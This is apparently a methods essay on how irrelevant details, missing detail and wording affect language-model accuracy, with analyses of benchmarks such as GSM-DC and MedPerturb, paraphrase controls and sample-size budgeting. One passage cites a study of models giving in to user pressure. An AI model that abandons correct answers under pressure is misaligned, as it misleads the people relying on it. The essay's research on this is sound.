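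We shouldn't expect the sizes of these effects to carry over to language models. The surveys measured opinions, which have no correct answer. Forgetting is also a less likely explanation for models, which have the whole question available while they answer. The framework is still useful because it separates changes that studies of models often combine. For example, Karim and colleagues changed the actors' names and the surrounding goods together when they adapted arithmetic problems to other countries.

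### Adding distractors one by one

An experimenter can add any number of distractors to a problem, one at a time, but each new sentence might accidentally change the answer. *How Is LLM Reasoning Distracted by Irrelevant Context?* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) avoids this with GSM-DC, a benchmark that builds each problem as a graph before putting it into words. Each point in the graph is a quantity, and an arrow from one quantity to another means that the second depends on the first.

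In the baker's problem, arrows lead from the number of trays and the rolls per tray to the rolls baked, and from the rolls baked and the rolls sold to the rolls left. A program could add the number of rolls with seeds, equal to half the rolls baked. Arrows may lead from quantities in the solution to the new quantity but never back, so the answer can't depend on the new quantity. The program then turns the relations into sentences and shuffles the distractor sentences among the others.

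The researchers gave six models problems with two to five reasoning steps and one to fifteen distractors, using 100 problems for each condition. They counted a solution as correct only if every equation in it was right and used quantities the model had already defined. On five-step problems, Grok-3-Beta's accuracy on this measure fell from 43% with one distractor to 19% with fifteen, and GPT-4.1's fell from 26% to 2%, while final-answer accuracy fell less.

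Even the scores with one distractor are surprisingly low for five short calculations. The problems use arithmetic modulo 5, which keeps only the remainder after division by 5, so 4 × 4 equals 1. The sentences are stilted, with phrases such as "each Arts Campus' T&T Supermarket", and the marking program requires a strict solution format. These conditions make GSM-DC a poor guide to how many errors a model would make on ordinary questions. The decline in scores is more informative, but GSM-DC, like GERB's red herrings, lacks a comparison with neutral text of the same length.

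Yang, Huang and colleagues also argue that distractors do more harm when a problem needs more steps. They describe the error rate with *m* distractors as roughly proportional to a power of *m*:

error rate ∝ *m*<sup>δ</sup>

The reported δ for Grok-3-Beta rises from about 0.11 on two-step problems to 0.49 on five-step ones. The second figure can't hold over the whole range, because an error rate that starts at 57% would reach 57% × 15<sup>0.49</sup>, or about 215%, with fifteen distractors. The two accuracies reported for this model, 43% and 19%, imply a δ of only about 0.13. The interaction between distractors and reasoning steps may be real, but these exponents are weak evidence for it.

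Distractors lowered scores much less after training on problems that contained them. The researchers trained copies of Llama 3.2 1B on problems with up to 15 steps and tested them on new problems of the same lengths. When the test problems contained distractors, a copy trained on problems with many distractors scored 78%, while a copy trained only on clean problems scored 36%. Both scored about 82% on clean test problems.

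### How much useful detail helps

In *DETAIL Matters*, Kim (2025) had GPT-4 write 30 reasoning tasks and then rewrite each one twice, making it vaguer each time. The average length fell from 124 tokens to 57. Two older models, GPT-4 and o3-mini, answered all three versions. With no special prompting, GPT-4 scored 60% on the vague versions, 70% on the moderate ones and 83% on the detailed ones, while o3-mini scored 34%, 51% and 68%. Detail helped most on mathematical problems, where average accuracy rose from 45% to 92%, and hardly at all on decision-making scenarios, where it rose from 52% to 54%.

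Much of the gain may come from information that the vague versions lacked. GPT-4's rewriting instructions were to keep the core question but "remove guidance and constraints". If "sells 71 rolls" became "sells most of the rolls", no model could work out that 25 are left. Nobody checked the tasks or their rewritten versions by hand, and there are only six tasks of each type. Kim acknowledges these limits and treats the results as directional rather than conclusive.

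The study also uses a questionable measure of specificity. Perplexity is a number that shows how hard a text is for a language model to predict:

perplexity = exp(−(1/*n*) Σ log *p*(token<sub>i</sub> given the tokens before it))

The detailed versions had an average perplexity of 45.7, which means that predicting each token was about as uncertain for the scoring model as choosing among 46 equally likely ones. The vague versions averaged 18.9. But typos also raise perplexity, so a garbled question would count as more specific than a clear one.

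Zi and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-Coder-14B solved 67% of a set of parallel-programming problems with the original descriptions and 97% with the most detailed ones. The detailed descriptions came from the solutions, so they were close to step-by-step instructions. The researchers also rewrote or regenerated 19 of the 60 after the same model did poorly with them, so the 97% partly reflects how they chose the prompts. On the easier HumanEval problems, the model's score rose from 28% with only the function heading to 80% with a 50-word summary and 92% with a 200-word one, then fell to 86% with the full description.

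Deleting a detail has no effect if the same information remains elsewhere in the prompt. In *Small Edits, Big Consequences*, Ismailov and Asanova (2025) deleted words from 50 programming problems in ten steps. They report that models still passed 85% of the tests after 90% of the text was gone, about as many as before the deletions. (They also describe each step as deleting 10% of the *remaining* text, which would remove only 65% in ten steps.) The shortened prompts still included a descriptive function name, and replacing it with a neutral one lowered the typical pass rate to 65%. The problems come from a public website, so models may have recognized them from the name alone.

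### A factorial test of a codebook

Çelebi and Penczynski (2026) give the best example of a factorial design in *Much Ado about Prompting*. They used language models to classify messages that people had written during economics experiments. One task was to recognize promises. Two others were to judge how many steps of strategic thinking a message showed, for instance whether a player reasoned about what another player would do. Human annotators do this with a codebook, which explains the categories. A label counted as correct if two annotators had agreed on it.

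For the strategic-thinking tasks, Çelebi and Penczynski split the codebook into instructions, a description of the game and an explanation of the theory. The instructions came in full or as a single sentence. The other two parts each had four levels, from absent to complete, giving 2 × 4 × 4 = 32 prompts. They made the intermediate levels by telling a language model to shorten the text in two successive rounds, deleting words without adding or paraphrasing anything. If the model followed these instructions, each level contained all the text of the level below it.

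| Model | Promises: minimal (%) | Promises: full (%) | Strategic thinking: minimal (%) | Strategic thinking: full (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.4 | 73.2 | 74.2 | 47.4 | 81.3 |
| GPT 5.4-nano | 60.9 | 64.3 | 52.5 | 70.2 |
| Qwen 3.5 397B | 70.5 | 66.2 | 50.1 | 83.0 |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 64.1 | 63.3 | 53.1 | 70.8 |

The last two columns show the first of the two strategic-thinking tasks. The full codebook hardly helped with promises, probably because the models had already learned what a promise is. It added 18 to 34 points on strategic thinking, which has a technical definition that the minimal prompt left out.

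The parts also interacted. With one-sentence instructions, describing the game hurt accuracy or helped only slightly when the prompt left out the theory, but it was useful when the prompt also explained the theory. With the full instructions, neither part made much difference to the two larger models. Testing one part at a time would have made describing the game look pointless.

The codebook's worked examples show how much the order can matter in practice. These are GPT 5.4's results on the same strategic-thinking task:

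| | Without worked examples (%) | With worked examples (%) |
|---|---|---|
| **Minimal text** | 47.4 | 84.8 |
| **Full text** | 81.3 | 84.0 |

When the examples are added first, they raise the score by 37 points, and adding the full text then lowers it by about 1. When the full text is added first, it raises the score by 34 points, and the examples then add about 3. Either one alone produces most of the improvement, so how much is credited to each depends on which is added first.

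Expanding the codebook by 50% to 275% with relevant explanations didn't significantly change the accuracy of GPT 5.4, the strongest model, and neither did adding irrelevant text of the same length. Both additions affected the smaller models when the prompt had no worked examples. However, these codebooks were unusually precise, and the test excluded messages the annotators disagreed on, so results might be less stable with vaguer categories.

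### A procedure for building the versions

1. Decide what the experiment should measure. Choose the details accordingly, and keep incidental and useful ones apart. For each ladder, pick one scale, such as the number of distractors or the specificity of the place.

2. Write the most detailed version first and make the others by deleting from it. This guarantees that the longer versions contain the shorter ones. It also exposes awkward combinations early. "A baker named Marta in Kenya" is clumsy, for example, so the country works better at the start of the sentence.

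3. Choose the design. For two or three details, a full factorial needs only four or eight versions. For five, half of the combinations will usually do. Use a single ladder only if its order has a practical meaning, and otherwise run at least one more in the opposite order.

4. Check that the answer hasn't changed. Have two people solve every version without seeing the answer key, and reject the whole item if they disagree about any version. For templates, a program can also recalculate the answer. Look for places where an added detail makes a second reading possible or a deleted one leaves the question unanswerable, and check that no deleted detail survives elsewhere, as it did in the function names.

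5. Check that each version reads naturally. Give readers one version each, so that they can't compare it with the others, and ask whether anything seems odd or out of place. If one version needs rewriting, make the same change in all the versions that share the sentence.

6. Add controls for wording, such as matched paraphrases. It also helps to repeat the design in several wordings. *AfriSyCo* (2026), a study of questions in African languages, repeats a four-version design in three families of wording and averages the results.

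7. Run every version of every item in a separate conversation, with the same settings and answer format. The number of items and repeats depends on how small an effect the experiment needs to detect, and costs grow quickly. Eight versions of 200 items with five runs each already require 8,000 answers.

8. Report the accuracy of every version as well as the averages. Decide before looking at the results which effects and interactions to test, since even three details allow seven (three single effects, three pairs and one three-way interaction).

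## How can the effect of a detail be told apart from the effect of its wording?

An experimenter can't add a detail to a prompt without also changing its wording. The usual remedy is to compare the edit with another of the same size that shouldn't affect the answer. In one set of medical questions, swapping the patient's gender changed a small model's answers about as often as an equally small rewording did. But this comparison can miss weak effects and effects that always shift answers in the same direction. A good test also uses several phrasings of the detail and records the direction of each change in the answers.

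### One detail, many texts

"A baker in Kenya" and "In Kenya, a baker" convey the same fact. If a model is more accurate with one than with the other, mentioning Kenya has no single effect. In medicine, "the effect of losing ten kilograms" is similarly ambiguous, because it depends on whether people exercised, had surgery or fell ill. Statisticians use the term *treatment variation irrelevance* for the assumption that all versions of a treatment lead to the same outcome.

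In *Compared to What?*, Yang and colleagues argue that edits to prompts violate this assumption, so they call even a one-word swap a compound treatment. An experimenter could specify the text exactly, but the result would then apply only to the words "in Kenya" after "A baker". The experimenter could also try many phrasings and check that the effect is stable. Yang and colleagues instead test whether a detail changes the answers more, on average, than a harmless rewording of the same size.

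### What else a detail implies

Better phrasing doesn't help when the fact itself suggests other facts. Kenya might suggest a particular currency, a level of wealth or a speaker of Swahili. Dafoe, Zhang and Caughey (2018), in *Information Equivalence in Survey Experiments*, analyze this problem for surveys of people. Let *Z* be 1 if the text includes the fact and 0 if it doesn't, and let *B*<sub>i</sub> be everything that reader *i* believes about the background of the scenario. The two texts are information equivalent if

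*B*<sub>i</sub>(*Z* = 1) = *B*<sub>i</sub>(*Z* = 0) for every reader

In one survey experiment, 3,080 Americans read about a country that was developing nuclear weapons and was described either as a democracy or as not a democracy. They then answered questions about what the country had been like ten years earlier. People who read about a democracy were more likely to think it was rich, mostly white and Christian, and allied with the United States. All ten background beliefs differed significantly between the two groups. If one group is less willing to attack the country, the reason could be the religion or wealth they assumed it had, rather than its being a democracy.

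Asking people to think of the scenario in general terms didn't help. Stating the country's alliances and trade reduced the differences in beliefs about those two things, but not in beliefs about its region, wealth or religion. The best remedy was a story in which chance decided whether the country stayed a democracy. In both versions a gunman shoots the president of a fragile democracy. The president either survives, and the country remains a democracy, or dies, and the army takes over. In another experiment, naming a real country, Iran, also reduced the differences in background beliefs, but didn't remove them.

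Language models make similar inferences. In *The Challenge of Using LLMs to Simulate Human Behavior*, Gui and Toubia (2023) had GPT-4o mini play a shopper and varied the prices of 40 grocery products from zero to twice the normal price. When the current price was higher, the model also filled in higher prices for the shopper's last purchase and for a competing product. As the price rose from zero, the simulated shoppers became more willing to buy and then less willing, whereas real people only became less willing.

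When the prompt in the Coca-Cola example stated the competing price, the simulated shoppers bought the drink whenever it cost no more than its competitor and never otherwise. Real shoppers often don't compare prices. Stating a background fact stops a model from guessing it, but can also make the model give that fact too much weight. Telling the models that the price had come from a random draw reduced the prediction error for every model Gui and Toubia tested, by between 1% and more than 60%.

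Names and identities also lead models to make assumptions. In *Measuring Stereotype and Deviation Biases in Large Language Models* (2025), Claude 3.5 Sonnet described a Black person as lower class in 12% of its answers, a White person in 4% and people of other races in none. *Reading Between the Prompts* (2025) reports that a Llama model replied partly or entirely in Spanish when users described themselves as Hispanic. Comparing the model's accuracy for Hispanic and other users would therefore also mean comparing languages.

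None of this can change the answer to the baker's question, which is 25 in any country, but it does limit what a fall in accuracy can show. A company that wants to know whether its Kenyan customers get worse answers should count everything the model associates with the word "Kenya" as part of the effect, but a researcher who argues that models reason badly about Kenya needs to rule out the other explanations. Naming a country could change the correct answer to a question about take-home pay, because tax rules differ.

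### Swapping a patient's gender

Yang and colleagues began with MedQA, a set of multiple-choice medical exam questions, and kept 919 diagnosis questions in which the patient's gender shouldn't matter. They swapped every gendered word, such as "he" for "she", and counted how often the answer changed. They also wrote a third version of each question that kept the original gender but paraphrased part of one sentence.

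An 8-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 changed its answer on 14.9% of the questions after the gender swap and on 14.1% after the paraphrase, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.27). Without the paraphrases, the 14.9% would have looked like strong evidence of gender bias. The paper's abstract gives only the 8-billion-parameter figures, but a 70-billion-parameter version showed a small, statistically significant difference, changing its answer on 7.4% of the questions after the gender swap and on 6.0% after the paraphrase (p = 0.04).

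The paraphrases had to be the same size as the edits they were compared with. For each question, a program calculated how much of the text the gender swap had changed:

share changed = (tokens inserted, deleted or replaced) / (tokens in the original)

GPT-5.2 then tried to write a paraphrase that changed the same share, to within half a percentage point. After each miss, the program reported the actual share and the model tried again, up to 50 times. If every attempt missed, the researchers generally kept the closest one that didn't exceed the target.

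In one example, a 28-year-old woman asks about pain in her arms when she sneezes. The gender swap changes one of the text's 58 tokens. The matched paraphrase also changes one token, replacing "somewhat" with "fairly" in the description of a "somewhat intense" ache.

Rewording more of a prompt changes more answers. Yang and colleagues paraphrased 100 patient descriptions to different degrees and asked Llama 3.1 8B whether each patient could manage at home. Changing 5% of the tokens changed 6% of the answers, while changing 60% changed 14%. Comparing a one-word gender swap with a complete rewrite could therefore hide a real effect of gender.

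Matching a paraphrase to an edit by how many tokens change works well only for small edits. When the target was to change at most 5% of the tokens, 153 of 157 paraphrases came within half a point of it. When the target was above 20%, only 43 of 196 did, and the rest changed too few tokens. For example, matching one emotional rewrite of the question about sneezing required 222 token changes, nearly four times the length of the original question, but GPT-5.2's paraphrase made only 142.

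### Changes too small to flip an answer

The flip rate ignores any change in a model's confidence that leaves its preferred answer the same. *Jensen–Shannon divergence* (JSD) compares the probabilities that a model gives to all the possible answers. It builds on the Kullback–Leibler divergence (KL), which measures how poorly one set of probabilities, *Q*, predicts outcomes that actually follow another, *P*:

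KL(*P*, *Q*) = Σ<sub>k</sub> *P*(*k*) log<sub>2</sub>[*P*(*k*) / *Q*(*k*)]

JSD compares both sets with their average, *M* = (*P* + *Q*)/2:

JSD(*P*, *Q*) = ½ KL(*P*, *M*) + ½ KL(*Q*, *M*)

It is 0 when the two sets are identical and 1 when they have no answer in common. The table shows two invented cases in which an edit lowers the probability of "yes" by ten points.

| Probability of "yes" before | Probability of "yes" after | Does the preferred answer flip? | JSD |
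|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 85% | No | 0.021 |
| 55% | 45% | Yes | 0.007 |

A drop in the probability of "yes" from 55% to 45% counts toward the flip rate, but a drop from 95% to 85% does not. JSD is about three times as large for the second drop, in which the probability of "no" triples.

In simulations by Yang and colleagues, JSD reliably detected moderate effects that the flip rate almost always missed. Its advantage was largest when a model gave nearly the same answer to every question. In one of their tests, Llama 3.1 8B answered "yes" for 99 of 100 patients, which left very few answers close to flipping.

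JSD needs the model's answer probabilities, which aren't available for models such as Claude and mean little when the answer is a long text. It also has no direction, so a detail that raises accuracy can have the same JSD as one that lowers it. For questions with a correct answer, an experimenter can avoid these problems by running each version many times and comparing how often the model is right. This would show a fall from 95% to 85% on the baker's question, even though 25 remained the most common answer.

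### Which effects exceeded the paraphrases?

Yang and colleagues next re-examined MedPerturb, a study that had found models more sensitive than human experts to a patient's gender and writing style. MedPerturb uses 100 patient descriptions and asks three yes-or-no questions: whether the patient can manage at home, should visit a clinic, or needs resources such as lab tests. It edits the descriptions in four ways: swapping the patient's gender, removing it, adding uncertain phrases such as "I think", and adding colorful language such as "really" and exclamations.

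The researchers compared each edit with two controls, a matched paraphrase and a fixed sentence added at the start ("A family member came with me to the appointment."). The table gives the results for the question about managing at home. Each figure is the flip rate after the edit minus the flip rate after the control, in percentage points.

| Edit | Model | Beyond the fixed sentence | Beyond the matched paraphrase |
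|---|---|---|---|
| Colorful language | Llama 3.1 8B | 26 | 17 |
| Colorful language | Llama 3.1 70B | 10 | 2 |
| Uncertain phrases | Llama 3.1 8B | 12 | 0 |
| Uncertain phrases | Llama 3.1 70B | 8 | 0 |
| Gender swap | Llama 3.1 8B | 2 | 0 |
| Gender swap | Llama 3.1 70B | 1 | 0 |

Whether uncertain phrases appear to matter depends on the control they are compared with. The phrases changed far more of the text than the fixed sentence did, so comparing the two can't separate the effect of sounding uncertain from the effect of a larger edit.

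Four edits, three questions, two models and five statistical measures gave 120 tests against the matched paraphrases. Only five were significant after a correction for the number of tests, all for colorful language with the 8B model. Since the five measures summarize the same model's behavior in different ways, the 120 tests cover only 24 separate comparisons, two of which showed an effect. This result needs some caution because many of the paraphrases for colorful language changed less of the text than the edit did.

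A method that rejects nearly every apparent effect might be too strict, so Yang and colleagues tested theirs on an effect that had to exist. They swapped the patient's gender and asked, "Is this patient male?" The answer flipped in 87% of cases for the 8B model and 96% for the 70B model, but almost never after a paraphrase. They also made the patient one year older, which should not change the answer to the same question. For the 8B model, four of the five measures showed no significant effect, but the fifth, KL, was just below the 5% threshold (p = 0.046). These checks show that the method detects a very large effect and rarely gives a false positive, but not that it would detect a modest effect.

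A gender effect did remain in a larger experiment, in which Qwen3 8B and 32B classified the people in 4,472 short biographies as professors or nurses. Changing a man to a woman lowered the log-odds of "professor" (the logarithm of the ratio of the two answers' probabilities) by about 0.5 in both models, and changing a woman to a man raised them by the same amount. A drop of 0.5 would lower the probability of "professor" from 50% to 38%. But the models were usually so confident that few answers changed. For the 32B model, the gender swap changed only 0.7 percentage points more answers than the paraphrase did.

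That excess is no larger than the 0.8 points that was not significant for the 8B model on MedQA. It was significant here because there were nearly five times as many biographies and the models' answers to them were less erratic. The difference in significance therefore doesn't mean that gender mattered more for professors and nurses than for patients.

### Can an effect no larger than a paraphrase's be real?

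It can, and there are several reasons why a comparison with paraphrases might hide it.

The paraphrases may change the meaning. A "fairly intense" ache arguably sounds a little worse than a "somewhat intense" one, and a doctor might reasonably treat it differently. If paraphrases alter the medical facts, they will change more answers than harmless rewording would, so a real effect of gender will have to be larger to be detected. Yang and colleagues acknowledge this and therefore call their test conservative.

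The MedPerturb samples were also small. Suppose the paraphrase changes the answers for 5 patients whose answers the gender swap does not change. By McNemar's formula, the gender swap would have to change the answers for at least 18 others for the difference to pass the corrected threshold. With 100 patients, the test could easily miss an excess of 5 or 10 points.

The direction of the flips matters as well as their rate. In an invented example, a paraphrase and a change from male to female each flip 14 out of 100 treatment decisions. The paraphrase moves seven patients from treatment to no treatment and seven the other way, while the gender change moves twelve from treatment to no treatment and two the other way. Only the gender change systematically disadvantages a group, in this case women (z = 10/√14 ≈ 2.7).

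This objection applies to one of the reanalyses by Yang and colleagues. DiscrimEval is a set of 70 scenarios in which a model makes a decision about a person, such as whether they should receive a benefit. Describing the person as Black instead of White raised Llama 3.1 70B's log-odds of answering "yes" by an average of 1.00, which multiplies the odds by about 2.7. None of the 14 demographic changes they tested, including this one, was significant when compared with matched paraphrases. But these tests compared only how far the answers moved, not in which direction. Paraphrases that pushed some scenarios towards "yes" and others towards "no" could move the answers as far as the change of race did, without favouring either answer on average. Comparing the average signed shifts would be a better test of discrimination.

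The paraphrase comparison can show that a model is unstable in general and not especially sensitive to gender, but many readers will also want to know whether they can trust the model. A patient whose diagnosis changes with a single pronoun has good reason to distrust it, whichever explanation is correct.

### Different cues for the same trait

Even a well-controlled experiment may depend on how it conveys the trait. Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026), in *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, tested this with 14.8 million prompts asking for medical, salary or legal advice. They indicated that the user was Black or White, and male or female, in several ways:

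- a note giving the user's first name, such as Tyrone
- a note stating the user's race and gender
- an earlier conversation with a real user from that group
- for race only, a translation of the question into African American Vernacular English, a dialect that many Black Americans speak ("I done had unexplained weight loss")

Cues about a user's race should not affect the advice. For each prompt, the researchers measured how much a cue shifted the answer given by Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 2 7B or GPT-5.2. When the type of cue was the same, the shifts for Black and White users had a correlation of about 0.98. When the race was the same but the type of cue differed, the correlation was only about 0.66. The way the prompt conveyed race therefore mattered more than which race it conveyed. This may be partly because each type of cue also changes the form of the prompt. Adding a note with an irrelevant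 fact, such as the user's favorite color, would show how much of the shift comes from having a note at all.

In eight of the nine combinations of model and advice type, Black users appeared to get higher or more positive answers with at least one cue and lower or less positive answers with another, with 95% intervals that didn't overlap. The direction also reversed in eight of the nine combinations for gender. A study with a single cue would have reported the opposite direction from the majority of cues 32.4% of the time for race and 22.6% for gender. Many of the differences were close to zero, where the direction means little, so these percentages probably overstate the practical disagreement, and the count of reversals is stronger evidence.

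The models often didn't connect a cue with the intended group. When asked for the user's race, Llama 3.1 and GPT-5.2 recognized the explicit label "Black" more than 99% of the time. They inferred it from names in 5% to 36% of cases, depending on the model and the list of names, and from earlier conversations in less than 2%. OLMo 2 never inferred from the dialect that a user was Black, yet it showed the largest differences between dialect and standard English. This suggests it was responding to the wording itself, although a model's stated guess may not reveal everything that influences its answers. The dialect test also had no White dialect for comparison, so it can't separate the effect of a Black dialect from that of nonstandard English in general.

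Tonneau and colleagues recommend using several realistic cues and reporting the result for each, not just an average. The same advice applies to arithmetic problems that vary the country. A question can indicate Kenya by mentioning it, naming the baker Wanjiku or giving prices in shillings, and there is little reason to expect all three to have the same effect.

### Controls for each kind of edit

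| What the experiment tests | Control | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A substitution: "Kenya" becomes "Norway" | A matched paraphrase that also changes one word | "8 rolls each" becomes "8 rolls apiece" |
| An addition: "On one tray, 5 rolls are slightly smaller than the others." | A neutral sentence of equal length | "On one wall, 5 pictures hang slightly lower than the others." |
| Any detail | Several phrasings of the detail | "A baker in Kenya"; "In Kenya, a baker" |
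| Any edit | Repeated runs of the unchanged prompt | The bare question, run ten times |

A matched paraphrase should change about as much text as the substitution, but which words it changes also matters. The baker's calculation depends on "each" but not on "Kenya", so replacing "each" with a less common word may hurt accuracy more than replacing "Kenya". Using several matched paraphrases that change different parts of the question is safer than using one.

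The added sentence about pictures has the same length, structure and number as the one about rolls. If both lower accuracy equally, it probably doesn't matter that the number describes rolls. Replacing "5" with "some" in both sentences gives two more versions, and comparing all four shows whether a number lowers accuracy more when it describes the rolls. Akimitsu's economics problems had no such control.

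Blank space is a poor substitute for a neutral sentence. In *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not*, Liu (2026) tested Qwen2.5 1.5B on academic questions from MMLU, with and without about 4,000 tokens of filler. Accuracy was 59.1% without filler, 57.5% with neutral text and 36.0% with blank space. Another method keeps the filler in place but prevents the model from attending to it. In a test where the model had to find a code number in a long text, filler hidden this way lowered accuracy by 46 points, while the same filler left visible did not lower it. Both methods produce inputs unlike anything a model normally sees, so their effects are weak evidence about the effect of length.

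The result doesn't prove that neutral text is harmless in general. Liu mostly tested models with 3 billion parameters or fewer, and finding a code number is much simpler than solving a problem. In experiments by Zhang and colleagues, even a few meaningless words changed some answers. An experimenter should therefore measure the effect of the neutral sentence instead of assuming it is zero.

**Several phrasings.** *Talked Out of the Truth* (2026) examines how often models give in to different kinds of pressure from a user, using three extra phrasings of each kind. Results varied 2.1 times as much between kinds of pressure as between phrasings of the same kind. That was enough to identify the two strongest kinds, but not to rank all the weaker ones. With only one phrasing of each kind, the paper might have reported a complete ranking that different wording would have changed.

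In other cases, a detail clearly has a larger effect than its wording. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) studies how the context in which a model is deployed changes its preferences between countries. The context made a significant difference in 22 of 60 comparisons (37%), while rewording the question did so in 10%. With the alternative wording, the context mattered in 31 of the 60, so the finding didn't depend on the original phrasing.

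The phrasings have to convey the same fact. "A Kenyan baker" isn't a safe alternative to "a baker in Kenya", because a Kenyan baker may live in Oslo.

Rerunning an unchanged prompt measures sampling noise but not the effect of rewording, so it can't replace a paraphrase control. Yang and colleagues ran each MedPerturb prompt ten times. In 14 of 24 comparisons, the edit changed the answers more than sampling noise did. In 12 of those 14, the effect was not significantly larger than that of a matched paraphrase. The two tests used different statistics, so the paraphrase control may not account for the whole difference in their results. Still, an experimenter who checked only for sampling noise would have reported many effects that might be due to wording.

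**Reversing the edit.** When an edit rewrites the whole question, it may also damage the facts. Dokme, Reichman and Heck (2026) checked for this in *TEMPER* by reversing the edit. They rewrote 900 arithmetic and science questions in six emotional tones, such as anger and joy, while keeping the numbers and relationships the same. In an example of the style, a student complains that "my teacher is such a jerk" before asking what score they need on the final exam.

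Across 18 models, the emotional versions lowered accuracy by 2 to 10 points, while unemotional paraphrases caused no such drop. The researchers then had a model rewrite the emotional versions in neutral language without seeing the originals, and most of the lost accuracy returned. If the emotional versions had lost a number, this second rewriting couldn't have recovered it, so most of the drop must have come from the style. This doesn't show that emotion itself was responsible, because the remark about the teacher is also an irrelevant detail. Testing an equally long but calm remark about the teacher would help to separate the two effects.

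### Crossing a detail with its wording

The controls so far compare a detail with something else. A crossed design tests whether the detail has the same effect in different wordings of the question. Take two wordings of the baker's question:

- Wording A: "A baker bakes 12 trays of 8 rolls each and sells 71 rolls."
- Wording B: "After baking 12 trays with 8 rolls on each, a baker sells 71 rolls."

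Each appears with and without the sentence about the five smaller rolls, and the experimenter does the same for a large set of other items. Suppose these are the results:

| | Without the detail (%) | With the detail (%) | Effect (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Wording A** | 80 | 74 | −6 |
| **Wording B** | 78 | 77 | −1 |
| **Average** | 79 | 75.5 | −3.5 |

The average effect is (−6 − 1)/2 = −3.5 points, and the two effects differ by 5 points. An experiment with only one wording would have found a loss of 6 points with wording A or 1 point with wording B. Similarly, several drops in accuracy on GSM-Symbolic were no longer significant when the solved examples had a different format.

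The difference between the wordings also depends on the detail. Wording B scores 2 points lower than wording A without the detail and 3 points higher with it, so on average they differ by only half a point. Someone who tested only the wording could therefore conclude that the choice hardly matters, even though the detail lowers the score by 6 points with wording A and by 1 point with wording B.

The detail lowered measured accuracy in both wordings, and by more in wording A, but these measurements contain chance error. If the errors in the two effects are independent, the difference between the effects has twice the margin of error of their average. With a margin of 3 points for the average, the average loss of 3.5 points would be distinguishable from zero, but the difference of 5 points would have a margin of 6 and could be due to chance.

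The figures don't show that this detail lowers accuracy by 3.5 points in general. Two wordings can't represent all the ways of asking the question, and with a third wording the detail might lower accuracy by 10 points or not at all. The figures also don't show why accuracy fell.

Adding the neutral sentence about pictures to both wordings would help to find the cause. Suppose accuracy with that sentence is 77% in wording A and 76% in wording B, an average loss of 2.5 points. The smaller rolls would then account for only the remaining 1 point of the 3.5-point loss. That 1 point is the average of a 3-point loss in wording A and a 1-point gain in wording B, relative to the neutral sentence, so it would be weak evidence that the smaller rolls matter at all.

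Crossing can also separate a detail from the facts that usually accompany it. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) criticizes a study that simulated Chinese people with prompts in Chinese and Americans with prompts in English, because any difference between the groups could have come from the language. Describing both nationalities in both languages would fix this, and requires four versions instead of two. In the baker example, if an experimenter suspects that "Kenya" makes a model imagine a small village bakery, they could describe both a small and a large bakery in each country, Kenya and Norway.

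## How many questions, wordings and repeats are needed?

A detail may lower accuracy on one item and raise it on another, or lower it by 6 points in one wording and 1 point in another. Even an exact repeat of the test gives a slightly different result. Estimating a detail's effect therefore requires enough items, wordings and runs, and many of one don't make up for too few of another. In the worked example below, asking 200 items once in each of five wordings gives a clearly more precise estimate than asking them five times in one wording, although both designs take 2,000 answers.

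### The language-as-fixed-effect fallacy

The underlying mistake is to assume that a result from one set of sentences holds for all sentences of that kind. The psychologist Herbert Clark described it in 1973 and called it the *language-as-fixed-effect fallacy*. Suppose 50 people read 20 sentences with a nested clause and 20 without, and take longer over the nested ones. A standard test can show that other people would probably be slower on these sentences too, but not that they would be slower on other nested sentences, because the experimenter may have happened to choose 20 awkward ones. Testing a thousand more people wouldn't help, since they would all read the same sentences.

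Forster and Dickinson simulated such experiments in *More on the Language-as-Fixed-Effect Fallacy*. In extreme cases, tests that allowed for variation among people but not among items, or the reverse, gave at least ten times as many false alarms as they should have. A test with a nominal false alarm rate of 5% would then find an effect at least half the time when there was none. Research on reasoning has the same problem. According to *Intuitive Logic Revisited*, psychologists who study syllogisms usually want to draw conclusions about syllogisms in general, not just the ones they used.

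Each rerun of a prompt gives another independent answer from the language model to the same question in the same wording. Ten thousand runs of the baker's question would show very precisely how the sentence about smaller rolls affects answers to that question in that phrasing, but not how it affects them in another phrasing or how other distractors affect answers to other questions.

### Dividing a budget

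Take an experiment in which *I* items each appear in the same *W* wordings, with and without the detail, and the model answers each version *R* times. The estimated effect is the average accuracy with the detail minus the average without it. Its variance is approximately

V<sub>item</sub> / *I* + V<sub>wording</sub> / *W* + V<sub>run</sub> / (*I* × *W* × *R*)

- V<sub>item</sub> is the variance of the detail's true effect from one item to another.
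- V<sub>wording</sub> is the variance of its average effect from one wording to another.
- V<sub>run</sub> is the chance variation in a single comparison, meaning one answer with the detail minus one answer without it.

The square root of the total is the standard error, the typical distance between the estimate and the true average effect.

As an example, we assume the effect has a standard deviation of 20 points across items (V<sub>item</sub> = 0.04) and 3 points across wordings (V<sub>wording</sub> = 0.0009). We set V<sub>run</sub> to 0.42, the value for a model with a 70% chance of solving every item, because each answer then has a variance of 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21 and the variances of the two answers add up.

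| Items | Wordings | Runs | Answers | Item term | Wording term | Run term | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1 | 1 | 400 | 0.00020 | 0.00090 | 0.00210 | 5.7 |
| 200 | 1 | 5 | 2,000 | 0.00020 | 0.00090 | 0.00042 | 3.9 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 1 | 2,000 | 0.00004 | 0.00090 | 0.00042 | 3.7 |
| 40 | 25 | 1 | 2,000 | 0.00100 | 0.00004 | 0.00042 | 3.8 |
| 200 | 5 | 1 | 2,000 | 0.00020 | 0.00018 | 0.00042 | 2.8 |
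| 200 | 5 | 5 | 10,000 | 0.00020 | 0.00018 | 0.00008 | 2.2 |

Five runs of one wording reduce the run term but leave the wording term at 0.0009. Even with unlimited runs, the standard error would stay above 3.3 points. Spreading the same 2,000 answers over five wordings reduces both terms and lowers the standard error to 2.8 points. Using too many wordings on too few items is also a mistake, since the standard error for 25 wordings of 40 items is hardly lower than for one wording of 200 items.

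If the only limit is the total number of answers, the best design runs each version once and has a ratio of items to wordings of V<sub>item</sub> / V<sub>wording</sub>, here about 44 to 1. Two hundred items in five wordings come close, with a ratio of 40 to 1.

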